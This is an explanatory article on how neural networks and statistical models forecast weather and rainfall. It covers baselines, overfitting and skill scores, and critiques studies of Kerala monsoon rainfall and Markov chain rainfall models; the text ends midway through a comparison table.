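# Neural networks and statistical models in weather and climate prediction: when machine learning forecasts better

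## How forecasting models are built, compared and tested

Forecasters use two broad kinds of model to predict the state of the atmosphere, oceans and rivers. Physics-based models start from an estimate of current conditions and solve equations for the motion of air and water. Statistical models fit a formula to past records, which can then be used to estimate, for example, next season's rain from today's Pacific temperature. Neural networks are statistical models. Meteorologists have used them since the 1990s to forecast rain, thunderstorms and road temperatures (Chase, Harrison and colleagues, 2022, *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II*). Networks that cover the whole globe now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026).

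Older statistical methods remain in use, and neural networks do not always beat them. Which performs better depends largely on how far ahead the forecast reaches and how many past cases are available to fit the models.

### What forecasters predict, and how far ahead

A weather forecast describes conditions on particular days, such as rain in Lagos on Thursday. A seasonal forecast gives only a total or average over several months, such as India's rainfall from June to September, and often states it as an anomaly, the difference from the historical average for that place and time of year. A climate projection estimates how the long-run average and spread of weather would change under an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. *Initialized Earth System prediction from subseasonal to decadal timescales* distinguishes several overlapping ranges between weather forecasts and projections, from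 about two weeks to ten years. Predictions in those ranges start from observed conditions. For a projection, modellers average many simulations so that chance fluctuations cancel and the effect of outside influences remains.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical states soon develop differently, and today's observations quickly become less useful for forecasting. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on detailed forecasts to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, which found that errors in their early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

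Vonich and Hakim also challenge the limit. They used GraphCast, a global weather network from Google DeepMind, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 so that each forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a subset of 61 forecasts some skill lasted past 30 days. But they needed to know the outcome to find these starting conditions, and it is an open question whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. The same starting conditions improved forecasts from a different network, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, which suggests that part of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

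To forecast more than two weeks ahead, forecasters rely on things that change slowly. The US National Research Council's *Assessment of Intraseasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction and Predictability* (2010) sorts these into three groups. The first is parts of the climate system that store heat or water. Unusual wetness in the top metre of soil lasts for weeks to months, and unusual ocean warmth lasts for seasons or even years. The second is recurring patterns, above all El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts rainfall over much of the world. The third is outside influences, such as the yearly cycle of sunlight and rising greenhouse gases.

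Another difficulty with slow signals is that they supply few examples. The weather changes every few days, so one year of records contains many separate cases, while a seasonal total may give only one independent case per year. Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* that seasonal data provide up to two orders of magnitude fewer examples than weather data from the same period.

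### Classical models and baselines

The comparisons often include three older families of statistical model. A Markov chain treats the weather as a sequence of states, such as wet and dry days, and assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the latest state or states. The modeller estimates these probabilities by counting past cases. For example, if rain followed 60 of 100 wet days in the record, the estimated chance of rain after a wet day is 0.6.

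In regression, the forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of predictors, with weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over the training data. The model has few numbers to estimate, and its relationships are straight lines unless the modeller adds curved terms.

The analogue method searches the record for the past states most like the present one and forecasts whatever followed them. Chaos theory offers a justification, since similar states evolve alike for a while. But close matches for the whole atmosphere are very rare, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that the method would need about 10^30 years of data. A single river is much easier to forecast this way, because the modeller can describe its state with a few of its recent flows.

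Every forecasting model should be compared with a simple baseline. Two common baselines are climatology, which always forecasts the historical average for the place and time of year, and persistence, which forecasts that the latest observed value will continue. Persistence is usually harder to beat over short ranges, and climatology over long ones.

Climatology is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. In *Decadal climate predictions using sequential learning algorithms*, Strobach and Bel (2015) combined eight physics-based climate models by regression and by three algorithms that weight each model according to its past errors. They fitted the combinations to between 5 and 25 years of a 30-year simulation and tested them on the rest. Climatology beat every combination for temperature, wind and pressure, whatever the length of the fitting period. When they added climatology as a ninth model,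 the weighting algorithms matched or beat it for temperature and wind, but only one of the three did so for pressure.

A weak baseline makes a poor model look good. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine a company selling rainfall forecasts that are 30% better than climatology to a government that does not realise free models are 45% better. To avoid this problem, Palma and colleagues count their seasonal network as adding value only where it beats both climatology and the leading physics-based system.

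### A small neural network, step by step

A neural network might forecast next month's rainfall anomaly from two inputs, this month's rainfall anomaly (0.5) and an ocean temperature anomaly (−1.0), both in standard deviations. The network consists of nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2.

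The node then passes this sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so here the result stays 0.2. This step lets the network represent thresholds and curves, such as an ocean signal that matters only when the land is already wet. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear regression.

An output node combines the results from the inner nodes. With one inner node, whose result is 0.2, and an output weight of 1.5, the forecast is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the observed anomaly is 0.9, the error is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and the squared error is 0.36.

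Training means changing the weights to shrink this error over the whole set of examples. For each weight the computer works out the gradient, that is, how fast the squared error rises as the weight rises. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For the output weight, the gradient is 2 × (−0.6) × 0.2 = −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 1.5 to 1.524 and the forecast from 0.3 to about 0.305, slightly closer to 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in the network. In practice, as Chase and colleagues explain, the computer averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples before each step and often goes through the full training set 50, 100 or 1,000 times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

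If training goes on for long enough, the network starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. Its error on those data keeps falling while its error on new data rises, which is called overfitting. Early stopping guards against this by checking the error on separate data during training. *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation data* (2023) used early stopping, ending training once the error on the separate data no longer fell. Dropout also guards against overfitting by switching off a random share of the nodes at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual examples.

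### Why forty seasons cannot support a large network

A modest network for a seasonal forecast might have twelve inputs, ten inner nodes and one output. The inner nodes need 12 × 10 weights and 10 constants, and the output needs 10 weights and a constant, which makes 141 parameters in total. A regression on two predictors has three parameters. Forty years of records give forty seasonal totals to fit. With more than three parameters per observation, very different sets of weights in the network can reproduce the forty totals almost exactly, including their random variation, and then give different forecasts for the forty-first.

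The same forty years provide far more data for training a global weather model. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 states of the atmosphere at one every six hours. In the version that Vonich and Hakim used, each state has 83 numbers (six variables at 13 heights and five more at the surface) at each of 65,160 grid points. The training data therefore contain roughly 290 billion numbers, about 8,000 for each parameter. If the network were trained on forty seasonal totals instead, it would have over 900,000 parameters for each number.

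This count overstates how much independent data the global case has, since neighbouring points and successive states largely repeat one another. A simple ratio also doesn't determine how well a network will do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to features of the weather problem that reduce the amount of data needed. The network has to represent only a smooth step of 6 to 24 hours, which it then repeats. An event in one region also serves as an example for similar regions. The data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, through which errors would spread to larger scales. Forecasts of a seasonal total for one region have none of these advantages.

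Palma and colleagues call overfitting "almost certain" when developers train large networks on such a short record. They describe the usual remedy, training on climate model simulations, which raises the number of examples from tens to thousands but also passes the simulations' errors on to the network. Reducing the inputs also helps. In preliminary trials for *BG4Sea* (2026), a network for seasonal ocean forecasts, versions that used data from a wider area or a longer history overfitted more and often failed to converge.

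A short record limits both training and testing. *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models* (2026) fitted a network to 60-year (720-month) blocks of an idealised El Niño record. The network's agreement with held-out data on one statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 depending on the block. Agreement between the training months themselves and the same held-out data varied about as much. The spread became small only at around 5,000 months, or more than 400 years.

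### Training, validation and test periods

Modellers divide the record into three periods so that overfitting does not inflate the final score. They fit the model's parameters to the training period, use the validation period to choose between versions of the model or to decide when to stop training, and use the test period only to judge the finished model. Names vary between papers. Strobach and Bel, for example, use "validation period" for the years on which they judge their forecasts, which are a test period in the sense used here.

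To build a network that detects lightning in satellite images, Chase and colleagues tried 100 random configurations of each design and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Some of that configuration's score is due to luck, so the score overstates how well it will do on new images. Testing it therefore requires a third part of the data, separate from the training and validation data.

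A test period can unintentionally become validation data. Aitken and colleagues describe a group that trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports its skill for 2021 to 2025, after using those later years to choose the model's inputs. The model then performs worse in real use than reported.

When the record is short, modellers often use cross-validation. They hold out one part of the record, fit the model to the rest, and repeat until they have held out every part. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), a system for forecasting El Niño, divides the years since 1981 into four such parts of about eleven years each. It also drops the 24 months on either side of each held-out period from the training data, because El Niño events last long enough for one month's value to reveal much about those of nearby months. Cross-validation gives a fair test only of the steps that modellers repeat for each held-out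 part. *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction* (2019) criticises studies that use the full record to choose the model and then cross-validate only the final fit.

A hindcast is a forecast for a past date, made after the outcome was recorded, while a real-time forecast is made before the outcome occurs. The same model, with the same parameters, can do worse in real time. One reason is that hindcasts often start from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with observations, including some that arrived too late for a real-time forecast.

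### Scores

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observation. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so an RMSE of 50 mm for monthly rainfall can be excellent during a monsoon but too large to be useful in a desert.

A skill score compares the error with that of a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

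A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that equals the baseline scores 0, and one worse than the baseline scores below 0. The score depends on the error measure used. A model with an RMSE of 40 mm against a baseline of 50 mm has a skill score of 0.20 in RMSE and 0.36 in squared error. Strobach and Bel instead divide the difference in RMSE by the average of the two values, which would give 0.22.

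Forecasters also report the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies, and for weather maps they commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. Correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, so a rainfall forecast that is always 100 mm too high can still have a perfect correlation.

Hydrologists prefer the coefficient of efficiency, or Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. It is a skill score in squared error whose baseline is the mean of all the observations:

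efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared departures of the observations from their mean)

This baseline is very easy to beat in a place with strong seasons. If one calendar month averages 100 mm of rain and another averages 400 mm, the overall mean is 250 mm. Each month's average is 150 mm from that mean, which contributes 150² = 22,500 to the variance. If each month's rainfall also varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 50 mm, that adds 50² = 2,500, for a total of 25,000. Climatology forecasts each month's average, so it misses only the year-to-year variation, and its efficiency is 1 − 2,500/25,000 = 0.90.

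| Forecast | Mean squared error | RMSE | Coefficient of efficiency | Skill score against climatology (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 250 mm | 25,000 | 158 mm | 0 | −9 |
| Climatology (100 or 400 mm) | 2,500 | 50 mm | 0.90 | 0 |
| A model that halves climatology's squared error | 1,250 | 35 mm | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A neural network with an efficiency of 0.90 on strongly seasonal data may have learned only the seasonal cycle. If every month instead averaged 250 mm, with a standard deviation of 50 mm, the same efficiency would mean an RMSE of about 16 mm, which would be a remarkable forecast.

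Real rivers behave like the example. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, report that a hydrological model scored 0.90 on the Drance, an Alpine river, where the mean flow for each calendar day scored 0.84. On the Lonza, the model scored 0.92 and the calendar-day mean 0.72, so the Lonza model improved on the mean much more than the Drance model did, although their efficiencies were nearly equal. Schaefli and Gupta propose replacing the overall mean in the formula with a benchmark of this kind, as the last column of the table does.

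Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, show that climatology's efficiency equals the seasonal share of the total variance when its averages come from the same years it is scored on. They also scored it at 20,338 river gauges on years left out of the averages. The median efficiency was only 0.11, but climatology alone exceeded 0.5 at 10% of the gauges, mostly in tropical monsoon and cold regions. Existing hydrological models had their highest efficiencies in strongly seasonal rivers, but were usually worse there at reproducing the year-to-year differences that a monsoon forecast is meant to predict.

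Probability forecasts need other scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day gets 0.21. The ranked probability score extends this method to ordered categories such as dry, normal and wet, and the continuous ranked probability score extends it to a full range of amounts. Forecasters also check whether the probabilities are calibrated. For example, events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time.

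### Four meanings of "outside the training period"

Most test periods consist of other years from much the same climate. They show whether a model has overfitted, provided they do not overlap with the training years. Aitken and colleagues warn that testing a global AI model in a new country does not make the test independent, because the training data already covered every country up to the final training year. Testing against rain gauges is not independent either if the gauges measured weather from the training years. Recent global models therefore have little data left for testing. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) had only two and a half years outside the models' training periods, too few to establish a reliable climatology.

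Events larger than any in the training data are a harder test, and they can occur even in an ordinary decade. Physics-based models solve the same equations whether or not an event breaks a record, but a fitted model has to extrapolate beyond its data. This can make its forecasts worse, but does not always do so. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes outperform leading physics-based ones for most variables and lead times, even beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the same for record heat, but does not rule out limits to extrapolation. A local record may also be a weaker test, because the training data can include similar events from elsewhere in the world.

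A model can become less reliable when the climate or the observing system changes, even without an extreme event. The relationship between the predictors and the outcome may shift, or new satellites and instruments may alter the inputs. *BG4Sea* lists this among its limitations, because its network uses data from a limited number of years and the ocean is still warming. *Winter forecasting of September/October rainfall* (2026) describes a method for southeastern Australia that relies on slow changes in the ocean. The method would not have worked 25 years ago and may stop working in the future.

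Publishing forecasts in advance prevents known outcomes from influencing the modeller's choices, which no division of old data can do. The Australian study reports good hindcasts for years of extreme rainfall, but states that modeller bias cannot be ruled out until the method passes a live test. Aitken and colleagues recommend depositing each forecast in a public archive when it is made. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can deposit them with a trusted third party, or publish a coded fingerprint of the file that anyone can later check against the original.

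## Monthly rainfall in Kerala: two neural networks and a spline regression

Kerala, a state on India's southwest coast, gets most of its rain from two monsoons, one starting in June and a weaker one late in the year. *Assessment of Pattern of Rainfall in Kerala and its Forecasting* (Gleeja and George, 2023) reports that the state averaged 9 mm of rain in January and 639 mm in June between 1991 and 2020. With seasons this strong, climatology alone can have an efficiency near 0.90, so a model can look accurate after learning only the average seasonal cycle. Two papers from 2001 used the same Kerala record to test neural networks, and neither reported climatology's error.

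### A network with adjustable node functions

In *On the predictability of Rainfall in Kerala*, Philip and Joseph (2001) used monthly rainfall totals from Trivandrum (now Thiruvananthapuram), the state capital. The record goes back to 1842, but it is complete only from 1893 to 1980. They trained their network on the data from 1893 to 1933 and then ran it to 1980.

To forecast June 1940, for example, the network used the rainfall of May, June and July in each year from 1936 to 1939. These 12 inputs fed 7 inner nodes, which fed one output, for a total of about 100 weights. The training period supplied about 430 cases, because the first four years could serve only as inputs. The most recent input came 11 months before the target month. Unlike seasonal forecasts for India as a whole, which usually draw on ocean temperatures, these forecasts used no information about the current year.

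Philip and Joseph chose these inputs by trial. Accuracy improved as they went from the previous 12 months to the previous 48, and fell when they added more. They then found that three months from each of the four years were enough for "good generalization properties". They do not state which years they used to judge this. If they used years after 1933, they chose the inputs using data from their test period.

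The unusual part of the network was its node function. Many networks use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Philip and Joseph let training change the curve at each node:

output = (a + tanh x) ÷ (1 + a)

Here x is the node's weighted sum and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At the start a is 1, which gives an ordinary sigmoid between 0 and 1. Backpropagation adjusts a along with the weights. If training lowers a to 0.5, the output runs from −0.33 to 1. Philip and Joseph cite their earlier work, in which this method beat fixed sigmoids on complex problems. They did not train a fixed-sigmoid network on the Trivandrum data, so it is unclear whether adjusting a helped predict rainfall.

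The training RMSE settled at about 0.085 after about 1,000 iterations, and the RMSE for the later years was about 0.09. The 6% increase suggests little overfitting. Both RMSEs are in scaled units, and a reader cannot convert them to millimetres without the scale.

The largest errors came in years when the rains started late or lasted into the following month. When the monsoon arrives a month late, the forecast is much too high for the first month and much too low for the second.

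### Did the rainfall pattern change?

Philip and Joseph also concluded from Fourier power spectra that Kerala's rainfall pattern had not changed in 87 years, and they presented this as reassurance about global warming. Fourier analysis represents a series as a sum of waves, and the power spectrum gives the strength of the wave at each frequency. Monthly rainfall in Kerala has a strong wave with one cycle per year, and waves with two or more cycles per year give the rainy seasons their shape.

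For the years after 1933, Philip and Joseph compared the spectrum of the network's forecasts with that of the observed rainfall. They also compared the observed rainfall of those years with that of the training period. The differences were smaller in the first comparison, and they took this to mean that the later rainfall had followed the trend of the training years.

Small forecast errors do not rule out a large change in rainfall, because the network made its forecasts from recent observations. Its forecast for 1970 used rainfall from 1966 to 1969. If rainfall had fallen steadily by 15% over forty years, a forecast that simply averaged the previous four years would lag the decline by two and a half years and be only about 1% too high. The second comparison is a more direct test of whether rainfall changed, and it showed larger differences. Some difference would arise by chance between any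 two periods, but Philip and Joseph did not estimate how much.

A power spectrum also contains no information about timing. If the whole seasonal cycle moved a month later, the spectrum would stay the same, even though the delay would matter to farmers.

The network did not fully learn the seasonal cycle. Even in the training period, the spectrum of its forecasts differed from the observed spectrum at one and three cycles per year. Climatology, a table of the 12 monthly averages for those years, would match the observed spectrum exactly at both frequencies, provided the spectrum covered whole years.

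Records from more stations show that rainfall did change in parts of Kerala. Soman, Kumar Krishna and Singh (1988), in *Decreasing trend in the rainfall of Kerala*, examined 75 stations from 1901 to 1980, nearly the same years. They found a significant decline in the eastern highlands and adjacent areas, where the second half of the period was 10 to 20% drier than the first. Krishnakumar, Prasada Rao and Gopakumar (2009), in *Rainfall trends in twentieth century over Kerala, India*, found that the seasonal pattern also changed between 1871 and 2005, with less rain from the southwest monsoon and more in the season after it.

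Whether rainfall in Kerala has changed depends on the period and the district. Chalil, Sahadudheen and Kasim (2026), in *Regional Rainfall Disparities and Monsoon Dynamics in Kerala*, found no significant statewide decline at 83 stations between 1951 and 2020, but notable decreases in some districts, especially hilly Wayanad. Rainfall was least seasonal in Thiruvananthapuram, of the 14 districts, because it receives substantial rain from both monsoons. Rainfall at Philip and Joseph's station may well have been stable, but one coastal station in the far south is weak evidence about the whole state.

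### Splines against a larger network

Also in 2001, Abraham and Steinberg's *Is Neural Network a Reliable Forecaster on Earth?* compared a neural network with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) on the Trivandrum record. MARS is a form of regression that fits bent lines instead of straight ones. Its basic term, max(0, x − c), is zero until the predictor x reaches a threshold c, called a knot, and then rises in a straight line. The mirror-image term, max(0, c − x), is positive only below the knot.

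For example, a model with two terms might forecast a month's rainfall from x, the rainfall in the same month a year earlier, both in millimetres:

forecast = 120 + 0.6 × max(0, x − 200) − 0.4 × max(0, 200 − x)

If x is 300, the first term is 100 and the second is 0, so the forecast is 120 + 60 = 180 mm. If x is 100, the first term is 0 and the second is 100, so the forecast is 120 − 40 = 80 mm. The forecast rises by 0.4 mm for each extra millimetre below the knot and by 0.6 mm for each extra millimetre above it.

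MARS finds the knots in two stages. The forward stage starts with a constant, tries many knots on every predictor, and adds the pair of terms that reduces the squared error most. It repeats this until it reaches a limit that the user sets. With 12 predictors and about 430 training months, there can be some 5,000 possible knots at each step, and a few will fit well by chance. The backward stage therefore removes the terms that contribute least. If removing the second term in the example barely raised the error, MARS would drop it, and the forecast would be flat for every x below 200.

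Abraham and Steinberg trained both models on the first 40 years and tested them on the remaining 47, using 12 inputs from the previous four years. Their network had two hidden layers of 12 nodes each and 325 parameters, including the constants. That is about three times as many parameters as in Philip and Joseph's network, for roughly the same 430 training cases. They trained it for 600 epochs with the scaled conjugate gradient method, which chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of the previous one.

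| Model | Training RMSE | Test RMSE | Change | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0780 | 0.0923 | +18% | 90 seconds |
| MARS | 0.0990 | 0.0832 | −16% | 5 seconds |

The network had the lower error in the training years but the higher error in the test years, as expected from overfitting. Abraham and Steinberg suggest more training data could have improved it. Early stopping or fewer nodes might also have helped. The smaller network's error rose by only 6%, but the two papers also differ in their training methods and perhaps in data scaling.

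MARS did better on the test years than on the training years. Fitting makes the training error as small as the chosen terms allow, so the error on equally difficult new data should usually be a little higher. The test years were probably easier to forecast, perhaps because they had fewer extreme months. If so, they were easier for the network too, and its 18% increase in error understates the overfitting.

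### Choosing a model by its test error

MARS beat the network by 10% in test RMSE, but the comparison probably favoured MARS. Adding a term to a MARS model never increases the training error, so the training error cannot show how many terms to allow. Abraham and Steinberg raised the limit five terms at a time and looked for the lowest RMSE. They plot the test error against the number of terms, which suggests that they used the test years to choose the model's size. They report only one design for the network.

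With 47 years of test data, luck may have contributed only a little to the MARS score. Still, the test period had also served as a validation period for one of the two methods. Abraham and Steinberg could have avoided this by setting aside the last ten of the 40 training years for validation.

The same problem is more serious when the test period is short. Gleeja and George fitted five neural networks to Kerala's monthly rainfall from 1991 to 2018 and tested them on the 24 months of 2019 and 2020. The network with the most inputs used the previous 14 months and had 8 inner nodes. Its RMSE was 44 mm in training and 160 mm in testing. Another network, with 4 inner nodes, used the previous six months and the same month a year earlier. Its RMSE was 94 mm in training and 149 mm in testing. Gleeja and George chose this second network, which had the lowest test error of the five.

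They then compared it with SARIMA, a linear model that forecasts from earlier values and earlier forecast errors, including those for the same month in previous years. SARIMA's test RMSE was 152 mm, and they recommended the network. But the difference is very small for a test of only 24 months. If the two models had been equally accurate in 23 of the months, an error of 241 mm instead of 200 mm in the remaining month would have produced all of it. SARIMA had the lower mean absolute error, 90 mm against 97 mm.

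### The missing baseline

Neither of the 2001 papers shows that its models could forecast anything beyond the usual seasonal pattern. Abraham also wrote a related paper with Philip and Joseph, *Will we have a Wet Summer?*, about long-term rainfall forecasts. *Prediction of Rainfall for Ethiopian Upper Blue Nile Basin*, by Bekuretsion and Beshah, reports that a Kerala study by Abraham and colleagues applied neural networks, MARS and neuro-fuzzy models (which combine a network with if-then rules) to annual rainfall.

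A simple calculation shows why climatology would have been a demanding baseline. Suppose that rainfall in each calendar month varies independently from year to year around a fixed average, with standard deviation σ. If the forecast is the average of that month over the previous n years, its expected squared error is

σ² × (1 + 1/n)

The RMSE falls from 1.12σ with n = 4 to 1.01σ with n = 40, almost the lowest possible for a forecast that contains no information about the current year. The networks had only four earlier years of data for estimating the season, while climatology could use all 40. A network can improve on the four-year average, for example by using neighbouring months, but it has little room to improve on the 40-year average.

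The ratio this formula predicts is close to the one in data from Bangladesh, which also has a strong monsoon. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) trained models on monthly totals at 35 stations from 1950 to 1999 and tested them on 2005 to 2013. Repeating last year's value for the same month (n = 1) gave an RMSE of 182 mm, 1.41 times climatology's 129 mm.

No model in that comparison significantly beat climatology. With recent rainfall as input, a regression had an RMSE of 130 mm, and two methods that combine many decision trees had 134 and 138 mm. SARIMA had a slightly lower mean absolute error than climatology but a higher RMSE. Alve and colleagues fixed the models' settings in advance rather than tuning them on the test years, and did not try a neural network on monthly totals.

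Their results also support testing on later years, as both 2001 papers did. When Alve and colleagues instead assigned months to training and testing at random, a tree-based model using only the station and the date had a mean absolute error about 7 mm lower than climatology's. On later years, its error was about 7 mm higher than climatology's. Under the random division, the training data included rainfall at other stations in the same months that the model had to forecast.

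Gleeja and George did not report results for climatology in Kerala either, but their SARIMA model's forecasts are close to it. With the coefficients they estimated, each forecast is almost entirely a weighted average of rainfall in the same month of all earlier years, with each year counting 12% less than the one after it. Their network was about as accurate as SARIMA, so it was probably also about as accurate as climatology.

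The linear baseline was much weaker in Krishnan, Mehta and Rai's *Weather forecasting and modeling using SARIMA, ANN and hybrid model*, published in April 2026. They fitted models to monthly rainfall at Pattambi, in central Kerala, from 1982 to 2015 and tested them on 2016 to 2020. A neural network had an RMSE of 126 mm and SARIMA 136 mm. A hybrid, in which a second network was trained to predict SARIMA's errors, did worst, with 155 mm.

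Their SARIMA model forecasts each month as 0.41 times last year's value plus 0.59 times the value from the year before, so each forecast leaves out most of the 34-year training record. If years are independent, its RMSE should be about 1.23σ, and that of a 34-year climatology about 1.01σ. Scaling down from SARIMA's 136 mm gives about 112 mm for climatology, which would be lower than the network's 126 mm. This estimate is rough because the test years included the Kerala floods of 2018 and 2019, and such extreme months would produce large errors in every model and narrow the gap between them.

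## Daily rainfall in 42 cities: Markov chains and machine learning

A rainfall derivative is a contract whose payout depends on how much rain falls at a weather station over a set period, usually a month. A farmer might buy one that pays out if June is too dry. To price it, the seller estimates how likely different June totals are, usually by simulating thousands of Junes day by day with a Markov chain. Cramer, Kampouridis and colleagues (2017), in *An extensive evaluation of seven machine learning methods for rainfall prediction*, compared this method with a neural network and five other learning methods in 42 cities. The network had the smaller error, and they concluded that it was better, but the comparison gives little evidence that it could forecast anything beyond the average.

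### How the Markov chain model works

The model first simulates whether each day is wet or dry. It uses two probabilities, the chance of rain after a dry day and the chance of rain after a wet day. Suppose they are 0.25 and 0.5. To simulate the day after a dry day, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the day wet if the number is at most 0.25. After a wet day, the limit is 0.5.

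In the long run, a share w of all days is wet. Half of these wet days have a wet day after them, and so do a quarter of the dry days, so

w = 0.5 × w + 0.25 × (1 − w)

which gives w = 1/3. A wet spell has a 0.5 chance of ending each day, so it lasts 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 days on average. A dry spell lasts 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 days. The weather in Atlanta is much like this. In the data of Cramer and colleagues, 31% of its days are wet, and its wet and dry spells average 1.9 and 3.9 days.

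This is a first-order chain, because only the previous day matters. A chain of order r looks back r days and needs 2^r probabilities, so modellers choose the order with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. Hosseini, Le and Zidek (2010), in *Selecting a binary Markov model for a precipitation process*, used such a criterion to compare models for Calgary with data from 2000 to 2004. A model that used only the previous day scored better than models that used only the number of wet days in the past 2, 3 or 14 days. Its fitted probability of a wet day was 0.26 after a dry day and 0.56 after a wet one. Adding the number of wet days in the past 28 improved the score further, so the chance of a wet day in Calgary depends partly on earlier days.

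The two probabilities also change with the season. Twenty years of records contain too few cases to estimate them separately for each date. If a third of days are wet, only about seven of the twenty 4 Januaries will be wet, which leaves about seven cases for estimating the chance of rain on 5 January after a wet day. The modeller therefore fits a smooth curve through the year, made of a few sine and cosine waves, to all the days together. This curve is the same in every simulated year.

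On each wet day, the model draws a random amount of rain from a fitted distribution, usually one of two kinds. A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale, and can produce many light days and a few heavy ones. A mixed exponential distribution combines two exponential distributions with different means. For example, 30% of wet days could come from a distribution with a mean of 20 mm and 70% from one with a mean of 4 mm. The average wet day then has

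0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8 mm

About one wet day in 41 has more than 50 mm of rain. A single exponential distribution with the same mean would give only one in 290, so the mixture is useful for heavy rain. Cramer and colleagues used whichever of the two kinds fitted each city better, and let its parameters vary smoothly through the year.

With these numbers, a simulated period of 31 days has 10.3 wet days and 91 mm of rain on average. The standard deviation of the total is about 53 mm. If the day before the period was wet instead of dry, the expected total rises by only 3 mm. The Markov chain therefore cannot predict a higher chance of a dry summer after a dry spring.

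### Forecasting a day and simulating a day

The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, this is 0.25 × 8.8 = 2.2 mm after a dry day and 4.4 mm after a wet day. The best forecast by this measure is therefore light rain every day, even though two days in three are dry. Its RMSE is 8.8 mm, less than 1% lower than the RMSE from always forecasting the overall average of 2.9 mm.

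The learning methods of Cramer and colleagues also forecast some rain every day, and none of them predicted daily amounts well. Cramer and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because the methods did not separate dry days from wet ones. But the example shows that even a model with exactly the right probabilities would forecast rain every day if the modeller chose it for its low RMSE.

The Markov chain, in contrast, produced realistic sequences of dry days, showers and downpours. These sequences make poor forecasts because the simulated downpours fall on the wrong days. If one simulated sequence is used as the forecast, its random variation adds to that of the real weather, which doubles the squared error. The RMSE is then √2 (about 1.41) times that of forecasting the average, or 12.6 mm in the example.

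### The comparison on 31-day totals

Cramer and colleagues then added up the rain over 31 days, the usual length of a contract. The machine learning methods forecast the next 31-day total directly. For the Markov model, the researchers simulated daily rain and added it up.

The 42 cities, 20 in Europe and 22 in the US, range from Las Vegas to Santiago de Compostela. The learning methods trained on ten years of data. Their inputs were the 31-day totals just before the forecast period and the totals for the same dates in earlier years. *New Genetic Programming Methods for Rainfall Prediction and Rainfall Derivatives Pricing* (Cramer, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, describes these inputs in detail. None of the inputs overlaps the 31 days to be forecast, so they did not give the learning methods part of the answer.

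The neural network was a radial basis function network. Each of its inner nodes has a centre, which is a typical set of inputs, and the node responds most strongly when the current inputs are close to it:

response = exp(−d² ÷ 2s²)

Here d is the distance between the current inputs and the centre, and s sets how quickly the response fades. The forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the responses. The version for 31-day totals had only two centres, so it was much simpler than the networks for Kerala.

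The other five learning methods were:

- support vector regression, which fits a smooth function and ignores small errors
- genetic programming, which starts from random formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones
- M5 trees, which divide the data into groups and fit a regression to each
- M5 rules, a version of the same method that uses if-then rules
- k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases.

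Cramer and colleagues chose the settings of the learning methods on ten other cities, without using the test year. This is better than the procedure in the Kerala studies, where the test data probably influenced the choice of model. They used the same settings for all 42 cities, which made the methods easier to apply to new places but may have raised their errors.

They ranked the methods in each city by error. In the table, a lower mean rank is better. The last two columns show the range of each method's forecasts as a percentage of the range of observed totals, for the median city.

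| Method | Mean rank, Europe | Mean rank, US | Forecast range, Europe | Forecast range, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.05 | 2.50 | 34% | 21% |
| Support vector regression | 1.90 | 2.82 | 26% | 22% |
| Genetic programming | 3.25 | 2.86 | 57% | 41% |
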